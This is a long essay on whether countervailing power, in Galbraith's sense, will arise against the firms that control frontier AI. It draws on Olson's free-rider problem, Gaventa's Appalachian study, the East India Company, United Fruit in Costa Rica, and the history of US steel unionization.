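# Will countervailing power emerge against the firms that control frontier AI?

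## Galbraith's claim and how to test it

Countervailing power is the ability of a strong firm's workers, buyers and suppliers to limit what the firm can impose on them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term in his 1952 book *American Capitalism* and argued that concentrated economic power tends to produce an opposing power among the people subject to it. It is an open question whether this will happen to the firms that control frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 the leading firms are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini.

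Each of these firms decides which models to train and release, who gets access, at what price and for what uses. Most customers use a model only by sending requests to the firm's computers, under terms the firm wrote and can revise. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but warns of a drift, in the name of safety, toward a world where a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. More developers are entering the field behind the leaders. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that prices had fallen, although entry remains expensive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor,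 call the industry highly innovative despite having few players, and suggest that a bit of market power might be a good thing.

### The argument of 1952

In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, Galbraith (2001) argued that new restraints on giant firms had grown up on the opposite side of the market, "not with competitors but with customers or suppliers". Earlier economists had looked for restraint from competitors. A textile mill that overcharged lost its customers to another mill, and an employer who underpaid lost workers to one who paid the going wage. Galbraith argued that this restraint had largely gone. Where three or four giant firms shared an industry, they avoided competing on price, and newcomers found it hard to get in. Most economists concluded that nothing else held such firms back, but Galbraith thought they had looked only at the firms' own side of the market.

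Competition restrains a seller through rivals who might make a better offer, and buyers need only take the best one. Countervailing power restrains a seller through a buyer or a group of workers strong enough to hold out for better terms, even if the seller's rivals do nothing.

Galbraith gave two reasons why such strength should appear. When a firm uses its power to overcharge or underpay, the people who buy from it or sell to it need to defend themselves. They also stand to gain, because whoever becomes strong enough can take a share of the firm's monopoly profit. He therefore called countervailing power "self-generating". Economists already used the term bilateral monopoly for a single strong seller facing a single strong buyer, but Galbraith rejected it because they treated the pairing as an accident. He thought the steel companies' power had done more than any organizer's talent to produce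 the steelworkers' union, and that the power of food manufacturers had produced the chain stores in much the same way.

Galbraith's claim that market power rewards those who organize against it makes his argument testable. He observed that American agriculture had no union of any consequence, and explained that the typical farmer had no power over his workers and no monopoly profit for a union to go after. He rejected the difficulty of organizing as an explanation because workers elsewhere had overcome worse. In California, where large farmers did have power over their workers, farm workers tried persistently to organize. This is the closest the chapter comes to a controlled comparison, but it supports him only partly, because he reported attempts to organize rather than success in checking the farmers' power.

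Coal mining and clothing fit Galbraith's claim less well, because their strong unions faced many weak employers. Galbraith explained that these unions stabilized prices and markets because employers in such competitive trades could not. In a hostile Marxist review, *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, Vance (1954) objected that a union cannot share in monopoly gains that do not exist, and that Galbraith was forcing his theory onto facts it did not suit. Vance's own explanation, the class struggle, is no easier to test, but the objection still weakens Galbraith's evidence. If strong unions face weak employers as well as powerful ones, finding a strong union opposite a powerful employer is poor evidence that the employer's power produced the union's.

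Galbraith listed conditions under which countervailing power fails to appear. Car makers and oil companies had avoided strong retailers by owning their distribution, and other producers sold through small dealers who depended on them. House builders were too small to bargain effectively with the suppliers of their materials, and he doubted that perfect competition among builders would change the price of a house much. People also need some minimum ability to organize. During inflation, when buyers want more goods than are available, countervailing power stops working because a seller with other customers waiting has no reason to give in to any one of them. Vance focused on this last exception, arguing that inflation was the normal condition of the age.

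Critics who dwelt on the exceptions annoyed Galbraith. He replied that, by their reasoning, finding one monopoly would be enough to deny that competition exists. That is fair, but it makes his claim one about what usually happens, and testing it requires counting cases, including those where no countervailing power emerged. Galbraith drew most of his examples from places where a check already existed. In his note for the 2001 reprint, he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

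### What government has to do with it

Although Galbraith held that countervailing power generates itself, he gave government a large part in supporting it. O'Connor (2014), in *Postwar Liberalism and “American Capitalism”*, quotes him calling this support "perhaps the major domestic peacetime function of the federal government".

The experience of farmers shows why he thought so. They sold to a few meat packers, canneries, tobacco companies and milk distributors, and tried to match these buyers' power by selling through cooperatives. In passages that Vance reproduces, Galbraith found "fatal structural weaknesses" in this method. A seller bargains well only if he can wait to sell, but a cooperative could not control how much its members produced or fully control their decisions to sell. Farmers who stayed out of the cooperative even earned a premium. The federal government began to help under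 President Hoover. Cooperatives that bought feed, fertilizer and fuel did much better, even without such help, because they could deny nonmembers the savings.

Readers have understood the government's role in different ways. O'Connor takes Galbraith to mean that the state helps weak groups gain bargaining power and then leaves the bargaining to private parties. In *When Berle and Galbraith brought political economy back to life*, a study based on Galbraith's papers, Chirat (2021) finds a second role in Galbraith's book, in which the state itself acts as a countervailing power. Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, suggested in a letter to Galbraith in the summer of 1952 that counting the state among the checks weakened the idea that the balance came about automatically. Lindblom was right, because if every law that restrains a powerful firm counts as countervailing power, the claim will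 hold as long as governments sometimes pass such laws.

In a 1953 review, Adolf Berle, a lawyer who had advised Franklin Roosevelt and whose work Galbraith admired, doubted that power always produces a counter-power and called this the "least satisfactory" part of the book. According to Chirat, Berle also pointed out that government is not a single actor and sometimes backs those who already have market power. Meissner (1953), a friendlier reviewer, held that Galbraith had no blind faith in an automatic balance and expected balance to take a long time to develop. Meissner worried that one power bloc might take over the government and use it to suppress the others.

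The two halves of Galbraith's position are consistent if a firm's power gives others the motive to organize and the law, in many cases, gives them the means. On that reading, the prediction for a new industry depends on what legislatures and courts do, which market power alone does not determine.

### Galbraith's change of mind

Galbraith later lost most of his confidence in countervailing power, as Skidelsky (1996) describes in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* In *The Affluent Society*, published in the late 1950s, Galbraith already doubted that the economy was as balanced as he had supposed, because advertisers manipulated consumers. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he "dropped the doctrine of countervailing power altogether". He now argued that large corporations planned their surroundings by setting prices, shaping demand through advertising and relying on government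 to keep total spending up.

Miliband (1968), in *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, a critique from the left, described how Galbraith had come to see the old checks on corporations: unions were in decline, companies managed what consumers wanted, and the state served corporate goals. Even a working check could help the firm. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted in 1967 that Galbraith now counted union contracts among the tools of corporate planning, because they spared the company the uncertainty of an unruly labor market. According to Chirat, Galbraith wrote in the 1970s of a "bureaucratic symbiosis" between the people who ran large firms and those who ran public agencies, and called government both a major part of the problem and "central to the remedy".

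None of this refutes the 1952 argument, because the later book had its own problems. Skidelsky, no admirer, reports the charge that Galbraith exaggerated the power of the largest companies and assumed a steady trend toward concentration where none existed. By 1996 Galbraith himself was writing that monopoly power had given way to international competition and technological change. In a new introduction to the earlier book, *American Capitalism*, Galbraith (1993) reasserted its core thesis, still using the trade union and the chain store as examples.

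The 1967 book adds to the earlier account that a strong firm can influence the people who might check it. It can absorb a union, shape what its customers want or draw an agency to its side. When an overseer comes to serve the firm it should be checking, this is called capture. The history after 1967 adds another possibility, that rivals on a firm's own side of the market erode its power before anyone on the other side has organized.

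### A formula for bargaining

Galbraith wrote without equations, but a standard result in bargaining theory, which descends from the mathematician John Nash's work of 1950, makes his argument easier to follow. Two parties can create something of value if they agree. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks break down. In an agreement each party receives its fallback plus a share of whatever is left after both fallbacks are paid:

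x = d + b(S − d − e)

Here x is what the party receives, d is its fallback, e is the other side's fallback, and S is the surplus, the total value they divide if they agree. The share b, which runs from 0 to 1, represents the party's bargaining strength. The other side receives e + (1 − b)(S − d − e), so the two amounts add up to S. The formula applies only when S is larger than d + e, since otherwise at least one side would do better to walk away.

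If the surplus is 100, a group of workers has a fallback of 20, their employer has a fallback of 30, and b = 0.5, then covering both fallbacks leaves 50 to split. The workers receive 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45, and the employer receives 55.

The workers can improve on 45 in three ways. They can raise their own fallback, for example by finding other jobs they could take. At d = 40, they receive 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. They can also lower the employer's fallback, for example by being able to stop production. At e = 10, they receive 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 55. The loss a party can impose in this way is its leverage. For any b, the workers gain 1 − b from each unit added to their own fallback and b from each unit taken off the employer's. The third way is to raise b by bargaining collectively.

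Galbraith's reward shows up in that third way. Suppose that workers who bargain one by one have b = 0.1 and that a union would raise it to 0.5. With a surplus of 100, the union would raise their receipts from 25 to 45, a gain of 20. With a surplus of only 52, barely more than the two fallbacks combined, their receipts would rise from 20.2 to 21. A gain of 0.8 will not pay for much organizing, which is Galbraith's explanation of why ordinary farms had no unions. His exception for inflation also follows from the formula. Suppose that a buyer takes the workers' place and the seller has other customers waiting. If the queue raises the seller's fallback from 30 to 70 and the surplus is 100, a buyer with a fallback of 20 and b = 0.5 gets 25 instead of 45, however large the buyer is. An AI firm with more demand than computing capacity would have the same protection.

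The formula has two limits that matter for AI. It assumes that both parties are already bargaining, whereas Galbraith's claim is about whether the weaker party ever gets to bargain. It also covers only people who have a deal with the firm. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator may have a serious grievance against the company that built it, but has nothing to withhold because the two don't trade with each other. People in that position have to work through someone else, such as a legislature, a court or the press. For AI, countervailing power therefore has to mean any organized check from outside the firm's own side of the market, which is broader than Galbraith's market examples suggest. There is a precedent for broadening the idea, since Miliband observed that it had become one of the foundations of political pluralism, the theory that many competing interests keep one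 another in rough balance under a democratic state.

### Five steps and three origins

Building a working check on a firm's power takes five steps, and Galbraith's own cases show efforts stopping at different ones. First, the people affected need a shared grievance, meaning they want roughly the same thing from the firm. Second, they need an organization that can act for them. House builders shared a grievance, since they all paid too much for materials, but they bought separately. Third, the organization needs leverage. The farmers' selling cooperatives fell short here because they could not hold back the crop. Fourth, it needs legal tolerance, because a court or an agency can treat a combination of the weak as a conspiracy. Vance reports that Galbraith thought the government was wrong to prosecute the grocery chain A&P under the antitrust laws. Fifth, the check needs durability, which is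 missing when a buyer's power vanishes in the next boom or a union becomes part of the company's planning.

A grievance grows into a lasting check only if every step succeeds. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, independently of the others, that would happen about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, and the steps are surely not independent, since a group with obvious leverage finds it easier to recruit. Still, the arithmetic shows how strong grievances can be common while effective checks are rare.

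Checks that pass also differ in origin. A self-generated check arises from the affected parties' own incentives, without help from law or government. The chain stores nearly fit this description. A state-enabled check is organized by private parties but lasts only once the law protects or permits it. A state-made check is a government action, such as an antitrust suit or a licensing rule. Galbraith's strong claim is about self-generated checks, while his remark about the chief peacetime function of government is about state-enabled ones.

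Every organization relies on the law to some extent, if only to sign contracts and own a bank account, so a check counts as self-generated unless it needed special protection beyond the rules open to everyone. If an organization was already winning concessions before the protective law passed, or kept winning them after a government withdrew the law, it was largely self-generated. A law that a group organized to obtain is also partly the group's own achievement. Galbraith noted, for example, that farmers had a long history of asking for the American farm laws.

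### Evidence for and against

The best support for Galbraith would be a pattern across industries in which organized opposition is more common and stronger where firms have more power, and appears after that power does. An individual case would support him if a firm gave a group something it had previously refused, such as a change in prices, working hours or rules, without a special law behind the group, and if the group then survived an economic downturn or political setback. If opposition arose only after a legislature or court had made it easier to organize, that would support the weaker claim that concentrated power creates the motive to organize.

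The evidence against Galbraith includes long periods in which people resented a powerful firm but never managed to organize. These are easy to overlook because failed efforts leave few records. The evidence also includes checks that collapse when a statute lapses, and checks that begin in opposition to a firm and end up serving it. Checks created by the state need separate treatment. A regulator that breaks up a monopoly has restrained private power, but this supports Galbraith's claim that the process is self-generating only if those subject to the monopoly organized to bring the regulator in.

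Some of the most visible evidence on frontier AI does little to settle whether countervailing power is emerging. Competition among 47 developers would produce the falling prices that the OECD reports even if customers were not organized. Open letters, polls and protests establish a grievance, which is the first of the five steps. A frontier firm would provide much stronger evidence if it granted an organized group a contract term it had resisted or access it had meant to refuse, or if it gave up a use of its models that it had wanted to allow.

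Timing is the hardest part of the test. Galbraith said that power and counter-power develop together but "not in precise step", and he set no deadline for counter-power to emerge. Frontier AI is a young industry, so the lack of a strong check in 2026 would not by itself count heavily against him. But the delay can't be excused indefinitely, and excusing it assumes, as was true of his steelworkers, that the people organizing will still have something the firm needs by the time they are ready to withhold it.

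## Why people with a shared grievance often fail to organize

Galbraith expected people who stood to gain from opposing a powerful firm to eventually organize against it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that they often won't, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. He listed "countervailing power" among the ideas that rested on the mistaken assumption that they would.

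### The free-rider problem

If a campaign wins lower prices or a better law, everyone affected benefits, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which is the free-rider problem. Olson pointed out that even national governments, which can appeal to patriotism and provide law and order, cannot fund themselves through voluntary contributions and have to collect taxes.

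Suppose 100 million people subscribe to AI services from three firms, and a proposed rule would save each subscriber $3 a year. Subscribers would gain $300 million a year in total, and each firm would lose $100 million. A campaign for the rule would cost $10 million, or ten cents per subscriber. If it succeeded, subscribers would get back thirty times that amount in the first year.

But if the chance of winning rises in proportion to the money raised, one subscriber's $20 raises it by only two in a million. That increase is worth $600 to subscribers as a group, but less than a thousandth of a cent to the person who gives the money. Even a certain victory would bring that person only $3, which is less than most people would want for an hour's work on the matter. By contrast, one firm could pay for a $10 million counter-campaign alone and still come out ahead if the campaign cut the rule's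 chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. If the three firms split the bill, a cut of about 3.3 points would be enough.

Small groups also find it easier to strike a deal. In the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that when two firms share an interest, each notices what the other contributes, so they can bargain over who pays. Among a million people, nobody notices when one drops out. Small groups can therefore defeat much larger ones. In his 1965 book, Olson cited the political scientist V. O. Key, who had observed that lobbyists for electric utilities were always at work while lobbyists for their customers were hard to find.

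The political scientist David Truman argued that hardship and upheaval lead people to form associations. He added that fear of "potential groups", which would organize if provoked, kept existing lobbies from asking for too much. Olson replied that American unions should then have grown most in the upheaval after the Civil War or in the slump of 1929 to 1933, but they grew more before and during the two world wars. Olson allowed that the law might explain some of this. He also saw that Truman's idea was hard to test, because one can always say that a group that stays quiet had no serious grievance, and Galbraith's defenders could say the same.

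### How some groups get around it

Large groups that last usually offer their members something besides the common cause. American farm organizations got most of their members by taking dues out of the rebates that farm cooperatives and insurance companies paid to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance. People join for these benefits, and the lobbying is a by-product. Other groups compel people to join, as unions did when they made membership a condition of employment. Olson thought that social pressure could also get people to join in a small group, or in a large one made up of small branches.

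Sometimes one member of a group has so much at stake that it acts alone, and the rest benefit without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a subgroup may also gain enough to justify acting for everyone, although its members then face their own free-rider problem. A few large publishers or corporate customers are therefore more likely to fight an AI firm effectively than 100 million subscribers are.

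These solutions are least available to the people who need them most. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of a job, and they have no workplace to picket. At the end of his 1965 book, Olson listed groups "who suffer in silence", including consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers. The federal labor law of 1935 had excluded the farm workers.

Olson's theory predicts less activity than actually occurs in some areas. People vote, sign petitions and march even though one person almost never changes the outcome. Olson argued that people ignore the effort or money an action takes when it falls below a certain threshold. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would vote their king out but would not give twenty shillings to be rid of him. Olson also thought his theory was of little use for religious and philanthropic groups. People who object to an AI firm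 on moral grounds may therefore organize more readily than the $3 example suggests, although he expected self-interest to dominate in economic matters.

### A coal valley and a trading empire

Free riding explains why people who are free to organize may not bother. In a company town, where one employer owns the houses and the store as well as the mine, a worker who organizes can also lose his home. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky-Tennessee border where a British company owned most of the land. He wanted to know why residents so rarely challenged the company when they had such obvious grounds for complaint.

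Gaventa built on work by the political theorists Peter Bachrach and Steven Lukes. A company with more money and more jobs to give out can win an open fight. It can also keep a fight from starting, for example when local officials who depend on it never discuss taxing its land. And people who have lost repeatedly may come to see their position as natural and stop making demands. Gaventa argued that power can keep people from forming the shared grievance that Olson took as given.

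Silence is hard to interpret because contented people are quiet too. Gaventa looked at what happened when the company's hold weakened, since people who protest as soon as the danger lifts had not been content before. Miners in the valley rebelled between 1929 and 1933, and their opponents put the protest down. Decades later, reformers in the miners' own union, the United Mine Workers, found little support there. The evidence comes from a single valley, and Gaventa could not directly observe what people would have wanted under other conditions. Looking back in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2019) emphasized that resistance in the region had been widespread, both in the past and in recent years, and that outside commentators overlooked it. This makes fear and defeat more plausible explanations of the quiet years than contentment.

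The East India Company went much longer without an effective check on its rule, and the people who did restrain it were seldom those it harmed most. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. Excluded merchants lobbied against the monopoly, and in 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company in return for a loan to the state. The two companies merged about ten years later. English weavers and cloth makers, who were losing sales to Indian textiles, won restrictions on printed cottons in 1700 and 1721. Both groups had a clear economic stake and access to Parliament.

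The taxpayers of Bengal could not organize against the East India Company, which took over the collection of their taxes in 1765 and kept collecting through the famine of 1769–70, which killed more than a million people. Parliament began to regulate the Company's government of India in 1773, after the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. Ministers lent the money, and that year's Regulating Act created a governor-general and required the Company's directors to show the government their correspondence from India. The Company's need for money gave ministers leverage that the people of Bengal lacked. The ministers were not neutral, since the Treasury had been claiming £400,000 a year from the Company since 1767.

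British merchants and manufacturers got Parliament to end the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813, but the Crown did not take over the Company's government there until 1858, after the Indian rebellion of the previous year. Parliament first seriously tried to supervise the Company's rule 173 years after its charter but only eight years after it gained Bengal's taxes, so how slow the response was depends on the starting date. Whichever date is used, the people under Company rule waited for someone in London to act.

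### United Fruit and the freedom to leave

The United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, operated in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 on land that covered about 9 percent of the country. It was the only employer on that land and required its workers to live there. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) found that the company had a lasting positive effect on living standards, although theory suggests that a dominant employer of this kind, called a monopsonist, will underpay. They linked the effect to the workers' ability to leave.

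Méndez and Van Patten used censuses from 1973 to 2011 to compare households just inside and just outside a stretch of the company's boundary that the government had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. Comparing banana districts with the rest of Costa Rica would have proved little, because the company had picked its land. The redrawn line roughly followed a river but went around existing plots, so elevation, slope and temperature were much the same on either side. Hardly anyone had lived there before the company came. The researchers counted a household as poor if it fell short on housing, sanitation, education or the capacity to consume.

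An earlier draft, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (2020), covers 8,786 households within five kilometers of that stretch. Of these households, 48 percent were poor, and those on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor. The published *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (Méndez and Van Patten 2022) extends the comparison to every part of the boundary with similar land on both sides. Among 13,850 households, the difference was 10.3 points. Former company land was also 21 percent brighter at night, and brightness is a common stand-in for income. The difference disappeared when the researchers shifted the boundary two or four kilometers in either direction, so a gradual change in the landscape is unlikely to explain it.

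Competition from coffee growers seems to be the explanation. They paid well at harvest time, and banana workers left to work for them. A company report from the early 1920s estimated that laborers in one division stayed less than two months on average. A 1925 company report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for workers' families to keep the workers from leaving. The company mostly reserved its services for employees and their families. Between 1947 and 1963, it spent 23 percent more per pupil than the government did.

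In their 2020 draft, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this explanation by comparing company districts with different shares of nearby land suited to coffee. Each additional percentage point of such land was associated with a 2.8-point lower chance of being poor in 2000 and 2011. The company's spending records were not detailed enough to compare places, so the researchers used poverty decades later as a proxy for what the company had provided. They therefore called this a "heroic calculation" and treated it as suggestive.

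They also used a model of the Costa Rican economy to estimate that the company raised national welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. These figures come from simulations, but they fit what other economists have found about forced labor in Peru's colonial mines and the Congo's rubber concessions, where workers could not leave and the damage lasted for generations.

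In the bargaining formula, coffee jobs improved the workers' fallback option, so they got more from the company without necessarily bargaining any harder. This fits poorly with Galbraith's theory, because rival employers restrained the company without workers having to organize. Organization may also have contributed, since banana workers held a large strike in 1934 and Costa Rica adopted a labor code in 1943, both before the period the school figures cover. The study also compares company households with their neighbors, so it cannot show how much more the company would have provided if it had faced a strong union from the start.

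According to an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (Augustine 2021), Van Patten thinks the findings apply to developed economies too. For an AI firm's customers, the equivalent of the coffee harvest would be another model that does the job nearly as well.

### Whether AI makes organizing cheaper

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, could do much of the routine work of organizing, such as finding people with the same complaint, drafting their claims, comparing contracts and negotiating for thousands of people at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related ability in an experiment published in 2024. An AI system read the opinions of people in small discussion groups and drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less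 divided. The experiment measured agreement and did not test whether people would pay dues or join a boycott.

Making it cheaper to organize does not remove the reason to free ride. If an agent cut the cost of joining the subscribers' campaign from $20 to one cent, each subscriber's expected return would still be less than a cent. A more hopeful possibility is that joining might fall below Olson's threshold, becoming so easy that people do it without weighing the cost, as they do when they sign a petition. This would help the campaign collect signatures and small contributions, but it would help much less if members had to give up a service they rely on every day.

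Much depends on whether the group can limit the benefits it wins to its members. An agent could negotiate a discount or better contract terms only for those who sign up, which would give people a reason to join. The farmers' purchasing cooperatives that Galbraith described worked this way. But if a campaign persuades an AI firm to train a safer model or refuse some military use, everyone benefits whether they joined or not. So agents seem likely to help customers more with prices and terms than with limits on how a firm uses its power over the public.

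Making participation easier can also make it less persuasive. In 2017, before modern language models existed, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies funded. Firms can use the same AI agents as their opponents, and officials who can't tell real supporters from fake ones have good reason to discount both.

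In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) proposes a more durable kind of organization, a "trusted data intermediary" that would gather valuable data from its members and bargain over its use, much as a union bargains over work. A country's public hospitals, for example, could pool their medical records and use them to build a medical AI that benefits its citizens. Prewitt argues that such a body would sometimes have to overrule individual members, which is a form of the compulsion Olson described. The essay contains no measurements, and Prewitt admits that few precedents have succeeded. He blames this partly on unclear law, which he calls "an insurmountable obstacle for ground-up organization". If he is right, data intermediaries would be state-enabled checks.

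Prewitt also doubts that specialized data will be critical to building the best general models, so withholding it might not hurt a frontier firm much. Members could use the data to build good models for their own fields, which would improve their fallback but do little to limit what the firm does elsewhere.

### Surveillance and dependence

AI also makes it cheaper to watch people who might organize. By 2020 Whole Foods, a grocery chain that Amazon owns, was scoring its stores by their risk of unionizing, using information such as staff turnover and the distance to the nearest union office. This shows that the company wanted to know where a union might form, but not that the scores prevented any. Employers could go further by using language models to read workplace messages that managers don't have time to read. Early detection matters because a new group may depend on two or three people,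 and an employer who identifies them can transfer or dismiss them before anyone else joins.

The law could limit how employers monitor workers. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, urged the board to presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organizing. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

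People who use an AI firm's model to organize against that firm face a further difficulty. Their plans pass through the firm's computers, and the firm can close their accounts. Even if it never does, people who fear losing access may keep quiet. A business that has built its daily work around one model is in a similar position to a miner who rents his house from the mine. It can move to another provider, but it has to rebuild much of that work first, which weakens any threat to leave.

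## How unions came to check large employers

Galbraith's leading example of power provoking its own check was the steelworkers' union. He recalled that as late as the early 1920s the mills worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every two weeks when the shifts changed. He held that this use of power led workers to organize, and that their organizing ended it. The dates fit this account poorly. The steel companies gave up the twelve-hour day in 1923, after church groups campaigned against it and President Harding pressed them to stop. US Steel, the largest company, did not sign with the union Galbraith had in mind until 1937.

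### Defeats in steel

In 1892 the Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers was one of the country's richest craft unions. It recruited mainly skilled men and had only 800 members at Carnegie Steel's mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, according to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a history textbook. The price of rolled steel had dropped by more than a third in two years, and PBS reports that the mill's manager, Henry Clay Frick, was determined to cut wages and break the union. When the union's contract came up for renewal, the company refused to renew it, saying that most of its employees were not members.

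The company shut the mill and hired 300 Pinkerton detectives to guard it. Strikers fought the detectives as they tried to land from river barges. Two detectives and six workers died that day, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, a labor history project at the University of Maryland. The strikers won the fight, but the governor then sent 8,000 militiamen, who protected strikebreakers while the mill reopened. The strike ended in November, and Carnegie lengthened hours and cut pay.

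US Steel, formed in 1901 by a merger that included Carnegie's company, defeated the Amalgamated again that year. In September 1919 about 350,000 steelworkers went on strike under a joint committee of 24 unions. The companies brought in strikebreakers, many of them Black workers whom unions had often refused to admit. Officials in Pennsylvania banned meetings and sent mounted police against pickets. The unions gave up in January 1920. In 1935 the Amalgamated had 9,869 members and no national organizers at work, according to the labor economist Galenson in *The Unionization of the American Steel Industry*.

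The steelworkers had a clear grievance, and the companies had monopoly profits for a union to share, but efforts to organize later broke down. Craft unions divided the workforce, so a company could settle with a few skilled men or learn to do without them. Strikes became less effective once strikebreakers could enter the mill under armed guard. The law gave workers little help, because an employer could fire them for joining a union or make them promise not to join. Judges enforced those promises with injunctions and applied antitrust law to strikes and boycotts.

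Concentration also made the companies harder to beat. A firm with many mills could move orders from a striking mill to a working one, and could hold out longer than the strikers' families could go without wages. Galbraith gave too little weight to how a firm's power helps it resist unions.

### The laws of 1933 and 1935

Congress first protected organizing across private industry in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Section 7(a) gave workers the right to bargain through representatives they chose, but the act provided no effective way to enforce that right. US Steel responded by setting up company unions at each of its plants. These were councils of elected employees that management controlled.

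After the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 act, Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act. The law barred employers from firing workers for union activity or running company unions. It required them to bargain with any union chosen by a majority of their workers, and it set up the National Labor Relations Board to hold elections and hear complaints. Many employers ignored it because they expected the Court to strike it down too.

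Someone still had to organize the steelworkers. The American Federation of Labor, the national alliance of craft unions, had 109 affiliates, many of which claimed some of these workers. John L. Lewis, who led the coal miners' union, thought it hopeless to divide them this way. Steel companies also owned coal mines, and he believed his own union would be in danger as long as the mills were nonunion. His union fits Olson's case of a group member with so much at stake that it pays for the rest. Lewis and his allies, who had formed the Committee for Industrial Organization (CIO), pledged $500,000 and set up a committee to organize steel in June 1936. The steel committee charged no joining fee and had 158 full-time staff by September.

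The organizers began inside the company unions, where they won over elected representatives and had them press grievances and wage demands. If management gave in, the union's supporters took the credit, and if it refused, workers lost faith in the company union. By November 1936 the committee claimed 82,000 members, about a sixth of the industry's wage earners, and the loyalty of 1,534 of some 2,500 company-union representatives.

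Autoworkers got a contract first. On December 30, 1936, workers at General Motors occupied body plants in Flint, Michigan, and stayed for 44 days. GM could have brought in replacements during an ordinary strike, but not while strikers held the plants. Other GM factories depended on parts from Flint, so the company's production nearly stopped. The sit-down was a trespass that the Wagner Act did not protect, and a judge ordered the strikers out. Governor Frank Murphy sent in the National Guard, as Pennsylvania's governor had sent the militia to Homestead, but he used it to keep the police and the strikers apart. GM recognized the United Automobile Workers on February 11, 1937.

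US Steel settled without a strike. Its chairman, Myron Taylor, had been meeting Lewis in secret since January 9. Lewis's committee got its contract on March 2, six weeks before the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act. Workers gained a minimum of $5 a day, a forty-hour week and overtime pay. The union bargained only for its own members, and its lawyer later said that it could not have won an election at the company.

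Galenson thinks that US Steel might well have won a fight, but with heavy losses. The company had lost money from 1931 to 1934 and was now earning good profits. There were also rumors that Britain, which was buying steel for rearmament, wanted a guarantee of uninterrupted production. In terms of the bargaining formula, the company had a large surplus to protect and a poor fallback if the mills stopped.

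### The companies that refused

US Steel's settlement is the best evidence for Galbraith's theory in this history, since no government official took part in the talks and the company gave the union something the company had refused for decades. But the law was already affecting both sides. The union had filed a complaint with the labor board about the company unions, and a US Steel vice-president had said that section 7(a) and the Wagner Act had "stiffened the backbone of the workers".

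The next-largest producers, Bethlehem, Republic, Youngstown Sheet and Tube and Inland, which the press called Little Steel, refused to sign a union contract, and strikes began in May 1937. On May 30 Chicago police fired on a crowd marching toward a Republic mill and killed ten people. The companies defeated the strike that summer, even though the union had more money than any earlier union in steel, a contract with the industry's leader and the backing of a law that the Supreme Court had just upheld. They came to terms only in 1941 and 1942. By then the labor board had ordered companies to reinstate strikers and disband company unions, courts had backed the board, and war orders had given the government far more influence over the mills.

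Little Steel is a useful comparison because the industry, the union and the year were the same. Organizers and the threat of a strike were enough to persuade a company that badly wanted to keep producing, but the Little Steel companies gave in only after several years of government pressure.

### How much the law explains

Freeman (1998) argues in *Spurts in Union Growth* that workers' loss of faith in business during the Depression drove union growth, and that the Wagner Act mostly channeled that growth into a less violent form. Union membership grew from 11.5 percent of the workforce in 1934 to 27.6 percent in 1939. In those years, unions organized about 1.8 million workers through strikes that forced employers to recognize a union, and only 1.0 million through elections. Membership also jumped abroad, rising in Norway from 13 percent in 1927 to 43 percent in 1939.

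Freeman explains such jumps with a simple model of an industry:

U(t) = (1 − r) × U(t − 1) + N(t)

U is the share of the industry's workers who belong to a union, r is the fraction of that membership lost each year as people leave or unionized firms shrink, and N is the share of workers newly organized. N rises with the effort unions put into organizing and falls with the effort employers put into stopping them. When few firms have a union, a firm that signs a union contract pays more than its rivals, so it resists hard, and the union has little dues money to spend. Once most firms have signed, the remaining ones have less reason to resist, and the union has more money to spend. Membership can therefore stay low for decades and then rise quickly once something pushes it past a threshold.

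The model fits unions' long failure in steel and the sudden change of 1937. It also helps explain why experts did not foresee the change. In 1932 George Barnett, a labor specialist and president of the American Economic Association, saw no reason to expect unions to become more influential in the next decade.

Freeman's strike figures are weaker evidence against the law's importance than they look. Recognition strikes had failed for decades, and those he counts took place after section 7(a) became law. An employer facing such a strike in 1937 had to consider that dismissing the strikers might be illegal and that the governor might not send troops to help.

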